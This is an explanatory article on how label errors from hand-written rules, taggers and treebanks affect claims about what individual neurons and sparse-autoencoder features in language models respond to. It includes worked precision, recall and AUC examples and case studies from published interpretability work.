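# Rule-based and tagger-based labels in neuron studies, and how label errors affect the findings

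## What a label is and how it is used to judge a neuron

Many claims in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks, take the form "this neuron responds to X", where X might be French text, capital letters or verbs in the past tense. To check such a claim, a researcher runs text through the network, records where the neuron is active, and compares that record with labels that mark where X occurs. The labels usually come from a short hand-written rule or from a program that assigns grammatical categories. Both make mistakes, so any finding about a neuron depends partly on the labels used.

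A researcher might want to know whether a neuron in a language model fires on past-tense verbs. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the neuron has an activation, a single number, on each token. A few examples are not enough to answer the question, because a neuron that is active on "walked" and "sang" may be inactive on half of all other past-tense verbs and active on thousands of tokens that are not verbs. The researcher therefore needs a yes or no for every token in the text, indicating whether it is a past-tense verb.

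### Neurons, features and firing

Here, a neuron is one unit of a network's hidden layer. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) gives its activation as σ(w · x + b). The unit takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector x, adds a constant b, and passes the result through a fixed function σ. In that paper's models, σ is GeLU, which leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad et al., 2020) uses the term more broadly, for any single dimension of any representation, including the output of a whole transformer block.

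A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one property of the text, and a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has neurons. One neuron in Pythia 70M, the smallest model they studied, activates on "factors" in "prime factors", on the fragment "International Coven", and on many other unrelated phrases. Someone who looked only at the twenty examples that activate it most strongly would miss most of this variety.

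Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to pull such mixtures apart. An autoencoder of this kind is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer vector, almost all zeros, from which it can rebuild the original. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses vectors 32 times as long as the original and puts the usual number of nonzero entries at a few dozen. Each entry corresponds to a direction in activation space, here called a feature. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an autoencoder to compare language models, the formula for the entries is f(x) = σ(Wx + b), much like a neuron's, with a curve (ReLU) that turns every negative value into zero. A researcher can therefore study a feature exactly as if it were a neuron. (Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" for the property in the text, which is a common source of muddle.)

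A feature does not automatically represent a single concept. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) examined an autoencoder with 131,072 features on LLaMA-3-8B and found that parts of speech matched groups of features rather than single ones.

An activation is a number, but the researcher needs a yes or no answer to whether the neuron fires, so they pick a threshold and count the neuron as firing when its activation is higher. Zero is the obvious threshold for features, because most of them are exactly zero on any given token, and Bondielli and colleagues use it. The choice is less obvious for neurons. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count a neuron as firing on a fixed fraction of inputs, such as the 5 per cent with the highest activations, and usually tune that fraction on a small, separate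 group of neurons.

### Three sets of tokens

Judging a neuron by a label involves three sets of tokens: those that have the property, those that carry the label, and those on which the neuron fires. The following example uses the sentence "She put on the red coat, waved and left", a crude rule that labels every word ending in "-ed" as a past-tense verb, and an imaginary neuron.

| Token | Has the property | Carries the label | Neuron fires |
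|---|---|---|---|
| put | yes | no | yes |
| red | no | yes | no |
| waved | yes | yes | yes |
| left | yes | no | no |

"False negative" and "false positive" are ambiguous here because either the rule or the neuron can be wrong. If the rule passes over a past-tense verb, as it does with "put" and "left", the error is a missed label. If the neuron fails to fire on one, as it does with "left", the error is a silent neuron. If the rule wrongly labels a word as a past-tense verb, as it does with "red", the error is a false label, and if the neuron fires where it should not, the error is a stray firing.

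Whether a neuron should fire on a word can be judged by the word's label or by whether the word has the property itself. If "red" is labeled as having a property it lacks, the neuron's silence on "red" counts as a failure under the label, even though it is correct for the property. A score measured against the labels is an apparent score, and a score measured against the property itself is a true score. Published scores are usually apparent scores, because the labels are what researchers have.

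Labels also apply to words, while activations belong to tokens, so researchers have to decide how to represent a word that is split into several tokens. Bondielli and colleagues use the first token, Durrani and colleagues use the last, and Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, average over all of them. This choice can affect the findings. If a model that reads from left to right splits a rare verb into a stem and "-ed", a neuron that responds to the ending will appear inactive to anyone who records only the stem.

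### The measures

In an invented example, a text has 10,000 tokens, 500 of them have the past-tense label, and the neuron's activation is always 0, 1 or 2.

| Activation | Tokens with the label | Tokens without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 9,400 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 |
| Fires (above 0) | 300 | 100 |
| All tokens | 500 | 9,500 |

With the threshold at zero, the neuron fires on 300 labelled tokens (hits) and 100 unlabelled tokens (stray firings), and it is silent on 200 labelled tokens. The seven measures below all come from this table. In the formulas, m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations on tokens with and without the label, v₁ and v₀ are the variances within those groups, s is the standard deviation over all tokens, and p is the share of tokens that carry the label, here 0.05. For AUC, a₁ is the activation on a randomly drawn token with the label, and a₀ is the activation on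 a randomly drawn token without it.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | hits / all firings | 300/400 = 0.75 |
| Recall | hits / all labelled tokens | 300/500 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| Difference of class means | m₁ − m₀ | 0.99 |
| Correlation | (m₁ − m₀) × √(p(1 − p)) / s | 0.68 |
| Share of variance explained | 1 − [p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀] / s² | 0.47 |
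| AUC | chance that a₁ > a₀, plus half the chance that a₁ = a₀ | 0.80 |

Changing the threshold trades precision against recall. If only an activation of 2 counts as firing, precision rises to 0.95 (200 of 210 firings) and recall falls to 0.40. F1, which is high only when both are high, falls to 0.56.

The balance between precision and recall can also suggest what a neuron represents. In their 2023 sparse-probing study, Gurnee and colleagues take high recall with low precision to suggest that a neuron is polysemantic or responds to something broader than the label, and high precision with low recall to suggest that it responds to something narrower. They found both patterns in Pythia 6.9B. One neuron fired on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. Another fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. These interpretations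 assume the labels are correct, and Gurnee and colleagues caution that precision and recall are defined only relative to the labels.

The definitions of precision and recall can also be swapped between papers. The formulas above treat the label as the truth and the neuron as a detector. Oikarinen and colleagues mostly treat the firing as the truth and the label as a prediction of it, so their recall is what the table above calls precision. In their toy example, a neuron fires on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat. For the label "dog" they report recall 0.67 and precision 1, which under the convention used here would be precision 0.67 and recall 1. They acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary and has left the literature with conflicting definitions, so readers have to check which convention each paper uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*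 (2025), for example, reports an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64 for written descriptions of features. It treats the feature's activation as the truth, so the 0.64 is the share of activating examples that the descriptions matched. F1 is the same under either convention.

The table omits plain accuracy because a neuron can score high on it without ever firing. The invented neuron agrees with the label on 97 per cent of tokens, but a neuron that never fired would agree on 95 per cent.

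Precision depends heavily on which unlabelled tokens the researcher includes. If the researcher keeps the 500 labelled tokens but draws only 500 of the others at random, about five stray firings remain, and precision rises from 0.75 to 0.98 although the neuron has not changed. Something similar happened with a neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95 on their sampled data, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in raw counts, and section headings accounted for the rest.

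For verb tense, the negative examples came only from other verbs. This design tests whether the neuron distinguishes "walked" from "walks" rather than from "the", and a score on one of these tests is weak evidence of how the neuron would score on the other.

The remaining four measures use the activations directly, without a threshold. The difference of class means is the simplest, and Antverg and Belinkov rank neurons by its size without training anything. Its weakness is that it depends on the scale of the neuron's activations, so doubling every activation doubles the difference. Correlation removes this dependence by dividing by the overall spread of the activations. The formula in the table is the ordinary Pearson correlation, simplified for a label that is either 0 or 1.

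Share of variance explained is the fraction by which the variance of a neuron's activations falls once the tokens are split by label. Gurnee and colleagues used it in 2024 to run several hundred automatic tests on the neurons of GPT-2 models, with some labels from simple rules about the characters in a token and others from a tagger. For a yes-or-no label, it is the square of the correlation (0.68² ≈ 0.47), so it ranks neurons in the same order as the size of the correlation but does not show whether a neuron's activation rises or falls on labelled tokens.

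AUC is short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of labelled tokens on which the neuron fires against the share of unlabelled ones. The AUC is the chance that a random labelled token has a higher activation than a random unlabelled one, with ties counted as half, so a neuron that does no better than chance scores 0.5. Because AUC uses shares within each group, it does not depend on the proportion of labelled tokens. AUC can therefore make a neuron for a rare property look better than it is. A stray-firing rate of 1 per cent barely lowers the AUC, but in the example those stray firings are a quarter of all the neuron's firings.

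Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures of how well a label fits a neuron on units whose function was already known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They checked how reliably each measure scored correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 0.81, AUC (with the label as the truth) 0.76 and the difference of class means 0.70. Most neurons inside a language model have no known function to check against, so for them this ranking is only a reasonable guide.

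### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict the label from a network's activations, without changing the network. Durrani and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict parts of speech from all 9,984 neurons of the model BERT (using "neuron" in a broad sense), and it was right 96.0 per cent of the time. When they retrained it on only the 400 most useful neurons, it was right 95.9 per cent of the time.

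A one-neuron probe takes a single activation, a, as its input. It is usually a logistic regression, which computes w·a + b and predicts that the property is present when the result is above zero. If w is positive, this happens when a exceeds −b/w, so the probe is a threshold fitted to the labels. Gurnee and colleagues in 2023 trained such probes to find the best single neuron for each of more than 100 properties, including past tense, and compared the results mainly by F1. A probe this small also has little capacity to memorise which words go with which label, a known weakness of larger probes.

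For groups of features, Bondielli and colleagues measure a version of recall called coverage. They first train a probe to rank the features for each part of speech, then compute the share of tokens with that part of speech on which at least one of the top k features is active. The smallest k that reaches 95 per cent coverage indicates how widely the model spreads the category across features.

Antverg and Belinkov warn that a good probe can hide a bad choice of neurons. In some of their tests, a strong probe using randomly chosen neurons beat a weaker probe using the neurons it ranked highest. They also warn that a property a probe can detect in the activations may have no effect on what the model does next. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* reports that in Pythia 70M, more features mark plural nouns than affect the verb's form when altered. Every measure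 in this section concerns what a neuron responds to rather than what it does for the model.

### Where labels come from

Rule labels come from a hand-written test on the text, such as a word list or a check for capital letters. Tagger labels come from a trained program that assigns a grammatical category to each word in its context. Gurnee and colleagues used the language-processing package spaCy to do this for their GPT-2 neurons. Gold labels come from treebanks, which are collections of text whose grammatical analysis trained people have assigned or checked. Bondielli and colleagues used a treebank called GUM, which has 252,284 tokens. A researcher can also give a language model a description of the property and ask it where the property applies. Error rates vary considerably by source and by property.

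Each set of labels is the output of a procedure that can make mistakes, whether code or a human annotator produces it, although papers often call whichever set they use the "ground truth". Even an annotator who makes no mistakes follows a guideline, and the guideline has to settle questions that the phrase "past-tense verb" leaves open, such as whether "bought" in "she had bought bread" is one. Two carefully made treebanks could label that word differently, and the same neuron would then get two different scores with no mistake in either set of labels.

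## Labels written as rules

Rule labels come from hand-written tests, such as "contains a digit" or "ends in -ed". These tests differ in how much of the text they use and in how closely they match the property the researcher cares about.

### Kinds of rule

The simplest rules test only the characters of a single token, for example whether they are all capitals. A program can therefore compute the label once for each entry in the model's vocabulary, as the 2024 study of GPT-2 neurons did. A suffix rule such as "ends in -ed" also tests a single token or word, so it gives "painted" the same label in "she painted the door", where it is a verb, and in "a painted door", where it is an adjective.

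Word lists have the same limitation, and ambiguous entries cause most of their false labels. To label people by occupation or sport, Gurnee and colleagues took names from Wikidata, a public database, and searched for them in the text. When several people shared a name, the researchers kept the person with the most recorded properties. Under that rule, the name Michael Jordan in a machine-learning paper would probably get the basketball player's label.

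A regular expression is a pattern written in a compact notation that most programming languages support. It can match several words at once, so it can use some context. For example, the pattern `had \w+ed` matches "had" followed directly by a word ending in "-ed", so a researcher can use it to exclude "had walked" from a list of simple past forms. The pattern would miss "had never walked", which would wrongly stay in the list.

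Some constructs need a small parser because the same symbol can mean different things in different places. In LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematics papers, one dollar sign opens a formula and the next one closes it. The parser can be a finite-state machine, a program that reads the text from left to right and tracks which of a few states it is in, such as "inside a formula" or "outside a formula". It also needs a counter to handle nested braces.

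A researcher can label text by writing system using Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode groups most of a script's characters into blocks, and the main Arabic block runs from U+0600 to U+06FF. Checking whether characters fall in that range quickly identifies Arabic script, but not the Arabic language, because Farsi and Urdu use the same script.

A likelihood-ratio score compares how probable a string is in the kind of text the researcher is looking for with how probable it is in text generally. The researcher chooses a threshold to turn the score into a yes-or-no label.

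### Exact rules and stand-in rules

Some properties are defined by the rule that labels them. For example, a token contains a digit if a digit appears in its string, so a correctly written test makes no label errors. The researcher still has to decide what counts as a digit. In Python, the pattern `[0-9]` matches only the ten familiar digits, `\d` also matches the digits of Arabic and Hindi, and the function `isdigit` even accepts a superscript ². Any of these is an exact rule as long as the researcher says which one they used.

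For other properties, the rule is only an approximation. The ending "-ed" accompanies the past tense often enough to be a useful label for it, but the label is wrong when a word has one without the other.

Whether a rule is exact depends on both its test and the claim it is used to support. The test "all capitals" is exact for a claim about capital letters but a poor stand-in for a claim about acronyms, because the common word "I" also passes.

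An exact rule can also describe the wrong property for the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model might have separate neurons for different reasons to use capitals, such as abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. If so, each of those neurons would have low recall for "all capitals" even though every label was correct, because the researcher had chosen too broad a property.

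### Listing a rule's errors before using it

A researcher can predict many of a stand-in rule's errors without labelling any text. The first step is to define the property the rule stands in for. Suppose it is the simple past, as in "she walked", which excludes participles such as "walked" in "she has walked".

To find likely false labels, the researcher can run the rule over the most frequent words in the text and read the matches. This will not reveal any misses, because a missed word never appears among the matches. For those, the researcher has to start from a source outside the rule, such as a grammar book's list of irregular verbs. For "ends in -ed", the two searches produce something like this:

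| Group | Examples | Error | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular past forms | went, took, wrote | missed label | add a word list |
| Past forms identical to the present | cut, hit, set | missed label | use context |
| Negative contractions | didn't, wasn't | missed label | add a word list |
| Shortened "had" | I'd, she'd | missed label | use context, since "I'd" can also mean "I would" |
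| Nouns, numbers and names | hundred, bed, Fred | false label | add an exclusion list |
| Present-tense verbs | need, feed, exceed | false label | add an exclusion list |
| Participles | has walked, a painted door | false label | use context |

The effect of each group depends on how often its words occur. English has only a couple of hundred irregular verbs, but they include be, have, do, say, go and make, so a rule that misses them misses a large share of the past-tense verbs in ordinary text. Because the rule misses the same verbs each time, the errors can even reverse a conclusion about which verbs activate a neuron most.

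Suppose a rule labels every word ending in "-ed" as a simple past verb, and a text has 1,000 simple past verbs, of which 450 end in "-ed". The rule labels 900 words: those 450 verbs, 300 participles, and 150 words like "hundred". Its label recall is 0.45 (450 of 1,000), and its label precision is 0.50 (450 of 900).

The researcher then adds a list of irregular forms, which finds 500 more true cases but also adds 100 false labels, because forms such as "said" and "made" are participles too. Label recall rises to 0.95 and label precision to 0.63 (950 of 1,500). An exclusion list for the 150 words like "hundred" raises precision to 0.70. The remaining 400 false labels are all participles. A longer exclusion list can't fix these, because the label is correct for some uses of the same spelling and wrong for others.

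Being able to write such a list is one of the main arguments for rules. Anyone can read a rule and see what it will get wrong, while finding a trained program's errors usually requires testing it. Rules also take very little computation to run on millions of tokens, and two researchers who apply the same rule to the same text get the same labels. But a rule that mislabels "hundred" once will mislabel it every time, so adding more text does not average out the error.

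Words split into several tokens add labeling errors that a list of words will not show. If the rule runs on token strings rather than whole words, it labels only the "ed" of a split verb and not the stem.

### Regular expressions for plain text and LaTeX

Gurnee and colleagues used both exact and stand-in rules in their 2023 study of the Pythia models. They made their plain-text labels by applying regular expressions to the raw strings of about 2.2 million tokens. The properties included a leading capital, all capitals, all digits, at least one digit, a leading space, and characters outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and symbols. The rules for all of these are exact. As they point out, a classifier could predict any of these properties by sorting the vocabulary into two groups, without using context.

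Failing to find a neuron for a simple, exact rule does not necessarily mean that the labels are wrong or that the model lacks the information. In one study, probes restricted to a few neurons did poorly at detecting particular prefixes and suffixes, while a probe using the whole layer reached fairly high accuracy. The researchers suggest that this information is already in the token's embedding, the vector that first represents the token in the model, so the model has little need for a separate neuron to mark it.

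They also built exact labels from pairs of tokens. For 21 compound words such as "social security", they collected 2,000 short passages ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in the first word followed by something else, and 4,000 ending in the second word preceded by something else. String matching identifies which words are present without error. The contrasting passages keep a neuron that responds to "security" alone from being mistaken for one that responds to the compound.

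For LaTeX, they took the first 1,024 tokens of each of 4,486 arXiv papers and labelled properties such as being in a title, an abstract, a subscript or the numerator of a fraction. They did most of the labelling with regular expressions and parsed the mathematics with a simple finite-state machine. For properties that depend on being inside a construct, as most of these do, they counted every token inside it and excluded the tokens that mark its boundaries. In a subscript, the label covers everything between the braces but not the opening "_{".

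Whether boundary tokens count as part of a construct can change a neuron's score considerably, especially when the construct is short. Suppose a tokeniser splits the subscript "_{i}" into "_{", "i" and "}", and a neuron fires on the first two. Under the policy of Gurnee and colleagues, the neuron's precision on such subscripts is 0.5 and its recall is 1. If the boundary tokens counted as part of the subscript, precision would be 1 and recall 0.67. Neither policy is wrong. A token that mixes content and boundary, such as "2}", needs a separate decision.

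A rule can also fall short of a property that has a precise definition. The LaTeX program determines exactly what counts as a subscript, but a short rule usually covers only the common ways of writing one. A search for "_{" misses "x_i", which is valid without braces, and a search for the standard equation commands misses equations written with an author's own abbreviations for those commands. A researcher should treat such a rule as a stand-in for the property until they have checked how many of the alternative forms it handles.

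A label for a whole document may also not fit every token in it. To find neurons for programming languages, Gurnee and colleagues used a software package to identify the language of each source file and kept the files it classified with over 90 per cent confidence. But source files contain licences and comments in English. They averaged activations over each file and skipped the first 50 tokens to avoid some of this text, which they describe as a very coarse clean-up. Many of the code neurons they found do not fire inside comments. If a researcher copied the file's label onto every token, the comment tokens would count as misses and lower the neurons' apparent recall, although English comments are arguably not code.

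### Likelihood-ratio scores for scripts, DNA and base64

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, relied on more elaborate rules. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single layer and studied four of the resulting features in detail. The features responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters, digits and two symbols. For each, they wrote what they call a computational proxy, a score that estimates how strongly a string s points to the context in question:

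score(s) = log [ P(s | context) / P(s) ]

Here P(s | context) is the probability of the string in a given context, such as base64 text, and P(s) is its probability across all the training data. A feature adds linearly to the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. They therefore expected features to track log-likelihoods and chose this form.

They estimated P(s) by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string. For base64, they treated each character as a random draw, with a probability of 1/64 for each of the 64 base64 characters and 10⁻¹⁰ for any other character. For DNA, they gave A, T, C and G a probability of 1/4 each.

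Some invented frequencies show how the base64 score behaves. Suppose the token "zF" makes up one in a million tokens overall. Its probability under the base64 model is 1/64², or 1/4,096, so its score is log(1,000,000/4,096), about 5.5 in natural logarithms. Suppose "the", without a leading space, makes up one in 2,000 tokens. Its base64 probability is 1/64³, so its score is about −4.9. The score separates odd strings from common words, even though both use only base64 characters.

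A feature's activation can also depend on earlier tokens, so Bricken and colleagues computed the score for strings of different lengths ending at the current token and kept the highest score. In the invented example, a "the" that directly follows "zF" gets a positive score of 5.5 − 4.9 = 0.6, as it should if the three letters are part of a base64 string.

The scores for Arabic and Hebrew use Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio P(s | script) / P(s) as P(script | s) / P(script). P(script | s) is set to 1 if every character in the string s is in the script's Unicode blocks, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. P(script) is estimated by applying the same test to a random sample of the data. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio. If 0.13 per cent of tokens are Arabic, a fully Arabic string scores about 6.6 and any other string of complete characters scores about −16.4. Because the score takes so few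 values, it is close to a yes-or-no test of whether all the characters are in the script's Unicode blocks.

Characters that the tokeniser splits are one exception. The Arabic letter ث, for example, becomes two tokens, neither of which is a complete character. For these fragments, Bricken and colleagues sampled occurrences and measured how often each belonged to the script. A positive score means only that a string is more typical of Arabic than of text in general, so a threshold of zero is generous here. A fragment that belonged to Arabic script only 2 per cent of the time would still score above zero, because the overall rate is 0.13 per cent.

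### Why specificity came first

Bricken and colleagues tested each feature for specificity, meaning that the context is usually present when the feature is active, and for sensitivity, meaning that the feature is usually active when the context is present. In the terms used for neurons, these are precision and recall. (In medicine, "specificity" means something else, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.)

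Towards Monosemanticity treats specificity as more important than sensitivity in order to rule out polysemanticity. One neuron in the model it studied responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A feature that fires only on Arabic script cannot be a mixture of that kind, even if it fails to fire on much of the Arabic. Low sensitivity might just mean that several features each respond to some of the Arabic text.

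The Arabic feature did well on this test. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25 per cent where the feature was barely active and 98 per cent where its activation was above 5. Bricken and colleagues give more weight to high activations because they have larger effects on the model's predictions. When they applied the same rule to the neuron that correlated best with the feature, Arabic accounted for only a small part of the neuron's activity, which was spread over many non-English languages.

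Sensitivity was lower. In a random set of examples, the feature did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A second feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. When the tokeniser split a character into two tokens, the main feature usually fired only on the second, and a third feature fired on the first. The labels were correct in these cases, so the misses are real gaps in the main feature's recall.

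For all four features, Bricken and colleagues also report a correlation between the feature's activation and the score:

| Context | Main label error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | misses sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases | 0.80 |
| Arabic script | misses punctuation shared with other scripts | 0.74 |
| Hebrew script | misses spaces and punctuation shared with other scripts | 0.55 |
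| Base64 | also labels other unusual strings, such as hexadecimal | 0.38 |

For DNA, they scored at least two tokens at a time, because a single token such as "CAT" is also an English word. They then reduced the score to its sign. When they looked at random examples where the feature and the label disagreed, the feature was indicating DNA in all but two cases. In "TGG AGT", for instance, the space made the label negative. The correlation of 0.80 therefore probably understates how well the feature tracks DNA.

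Another disagreement is harder to classify. The feature fired on the marks between "5" and "TCT" in "5'-TCT", a standard way to begin a sequence. Those marks are not DNA, but DNA should follow them, and switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting what came next. Whether the feature fired in error depends on whether the property is "is DNA" or "DNA comes next". The feature also failed to fire on a token that the label had correctly marked as DNA. It started firing one token later, and Bricken and colleagues note that it may miss the first few tokens of a sequence.

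The Hebrew label wrongly excludes every token that ends in a space or a comma, even in the middle of a Hebrew sentence, because its rule rejects any string with a character from outside the Hebrew blocks. The feature often fires strongly on these tokens, and each firing counts as stray. Some of the feature's shortfall appears to be real rather than caused by the label, since a different feature fires on the first byte of split Hebrew characters.

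The base64 rule, by contrast, is too broad. It gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F, because they look nothing like ordinary text. The model has a separate feature for hexadecimal, and the base64 feature doesn't activate on it, which lowers that feature's correlation with the rule. Bricken and colleagues think this explains most of the low correlation.

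This may not fully explain the lower correlation, because the same autoencoder had three base64 features. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the strongest examples for each feature, and only the third feature's examples contained stretches that decoded to readable ASCII text. In a smaller autoencoder with 512 features, a single feature appeared to cover all base64 strings. A general base64 label would fit that feature better than any of the three. Bricken and colleagues do not report how much each cause lowered the correlation.

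A comparison that uses no labels supports the view that the base64 feature's low correlation with its label is partly due to the label. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start and, for each of the four features, looked for the feature in the second model whose activations matched it best. The correlations were 0.91 for Arabic, 0.92 for DNA and Hebrew, and 0.85 for base64. The base64 feature was nearly as reproducible as the others, even though its correlation with its label was less than half the DNA feature's. The label correlations in the table should not be used to rank the features, because they also depend on the quality of each rule.

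A label that misses real cases makes a feature look less specific than it is, so the 81 per cent for Arabic is probably conservative. A label that is too broad can have the opposite effect, because firings on hexadecimal would count as firings on base64. Bricken and colleagues supplemented the base64 score by reading random examples at each level of activation. They also acknowledge that they picked these four features because the contexts were easy to define. A simple rule would be hard to write for most features, such as one for text about fantasy games.

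### Rules in recent work on sparse autoencoders

Researchers still use rule labels for features, but their checks do not always test the labels. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, grouped 2,048 features from GPT-2 Small into ten clusters by which tokens occurred together near strong activations. They labelled each token as symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed by its main type of character, and gave each feature the most common label among its top 30 tokens. They measured purity, the share of features whose label matched the most common label in their cluster.

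Their method scored 0.760, compared with 0.754 for clusters based on the features' directions and 0.854 for clusters based on simple token counts. Among the direction-based clusters, the symbolic ones also had a purity of 0.754, and none was mainly alphabetic. If all ten were mainly symbolic, about 75 per cent of all the features had the symbolic label, and putting every feature into a single cluster would also have scored 0.754.

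The label definitions therefore matter a good deal. Digits appear in the definitions of both "symbolic" and "numeric", and only ASCII letters count as alphabetic, although the test text included Japanese. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues repeated the clustering with different settings, random seeds and selections of features, and ran a small test on Python code. These checks address whether the clusters are stable, but they would not reveal a labelling rule that put tokens in the wrong class every time.

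Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Embeddings*, reversed the usual procedure by writing rules to imitate features. They wanted a fast way to choose which language model should answer a query. They sorted 16,384 features into 128 groups and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write regular expressions for each group. The model revised the expressions based on how well they ranked documents by the group's activity, measured with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. The researchers fitted the rules on 13,394 documents, then froze them and measured their agreement with the features on 6,641 others.

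Testing on separate documents guards against a rule that fits one set of texts by luck. But the test compares totals for whole documents, so a rule could agree well with a group of features without ever matching the tokens on which they fire. A rule fitted to a feature is also no longer an independent test of what the feature represents. High agreement would show that the rule was fitted successfully, which was enough for choosing a model but would be weak support for a claim such as "this feature responds to past-tense verbs".

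In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a language model reads ten typical strong activations of a feature and decides whether one surface rule, such as an exact token, a fixed phrase or a piece of markup, explains at least eight of them. If so, the feature does not count as representing a broader concept. This is a sensible way to filter out features that only track spelling. But it examines only places where the feature is active, so it cannot show how often the rule applies where the feature is inactive.

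*Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features in a notation that looks like a regular expression but can include categories of meaning. One of its example patterns is the word "of" followed by a capitalised word, which an ordinary program could find. Another is "American football position", which a program could find only with a word list. A language model therefore labels each passage as a match or not, so the labels include the model's errors even though the description looks like a rule.

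## Labels from taggers, treebanks and language models

A rule that checks only spelling cannot distinguish the simple past in "she walked" from the participle in "she has walked", but a tagger often can because it uses the surrounding words. Researchers can also take labels from text that people have analysed by hand, or generate them with a language model. These sources handle context better than a word list does, but their errors are harder to predict.

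### How a tagger uses context

CLAWS is the tagger used for the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English. UCREL, a research centre at Lancaster University, built CLAWS and describes its stages in the *BNC2 POS-tagging Manual*. The program splits the text into words and gives each word every tag it could have. It then uses context to choose one tag for each word, handles idioms and runs a corrective pass. Finally, it gives two tags to some words whose correct tag is uncertain.

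Statistical taggers choose between tags with probabilities estimated from text that people have already tagged. Suppose "walked" could be a simple past or a participle. A basic tagger multiplies the chance that each tag follows the previous word's tag by the chance that a word with that tag is "walked". With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Words before "walked" | Simple past | Participle |
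|---|---|---|
| she | 0.20 × 0.002 = 0.0004 | 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 |
| she had | 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002 | 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004 |
| she had never | 0.06 × 0.002 = 0.00012 | 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 |

The higher score is correct in the first two rows but wrong in the third, where the only context is that "never" is an adverb. The regular expression `had \w+ed` fails on the same phrase. A tagger that uses the previous two words would label it correctly, but could still fail on "had never really walked".

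Newer taggers, including those in spaCy and Stanza (a similar package from Stanford University), use neural networks. The network turns each word into a vector that also depends on the surrounding words, and a classifier scores every possible tag for that vector. Another classifier can do the same for morphological properties such as tense and number. To label dependency roles, a parser links each word to the word it depends on and names the link. In "she walked the dog", it should link "dog" to "walked" as its object.

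All these programs also learn the conventions of the text they train on. Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that covers many languages, marks "walked" in "she has walked" as both past tense and a participle. The Penn Treebank, an older hand-checked collection of American English, gives past-tense verbs and past participles different tags. A researcher who wants only the simple past from a Universal Dependencies tagger therefore has to select verbs tagged as both past tense and finite. Otherwise, thousands of participles will get the label even if the tagger makes no mistakes.

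### Matching word labels to tokens

The tagger and the language model's tokeniser may split the text in different places, which makes it harder to transfer word labels to tokens. Treebanks and most English taggers split "didn't" into "did" and "n't", so that the verb and the negation can have separate labels. GPT-2's tokeniser splits it into "didn" and "'t", so the first token contains the whole past-tense verb and one letter of the negation.

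Researchers usually match the two by character position, and the outcome depends on a detail of the code:

| How the code labels a token | "didn" | "'t" |
|---|---|---|
| by its first letter | past tense | not past tense |
| by its last character | not past tense | not past tense |
| only if it fits inside one word | no label | not past tense |
| by any overlap with a past-tense verb | past tense | not past tense |

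The second policy removes the past-tense label from every "didn't", "wasn't" and "hadn't", even if the tagger labelled them all correctly. The third policy has the same effect if the researcher treats unlabelled tokens as not past tense. Matching by overlap avoids this problem for tense, but it would put a negation label on "didn" as well as "'t".

Spaces cause another common error. A GPT-2 token for a word in mid-sentence usually includes the space before it, and that space belongs to no word in the tagger's output. Code that looks up the label at a token's first character will therefore find none for most of the text. A researcher who rebuilds sentences from a treebank by joining its words with spaces will also produce strings such as "did n't", which is rare in the model's training data and which the tokeniser splits differently from "didn't".

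The treebank supplied sentences one at a time, so for their 2023 study of the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues merged sentences from the same document, which gave the model the earlier sentences as context, as in ordinary text. They then aligned the tokens and mapped the labels across by character.

Labels that are off by one token can produce a false finding. In a 2024 study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues deliberately shifted their labels by one token and found many neurons that respond to the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6. If a researcher's code shifted the labels by accident, neurons that respond to the current token would appear to respond to the previous one. Researchers can quickly rule this out by printing a few dozen tokens next to their labels.

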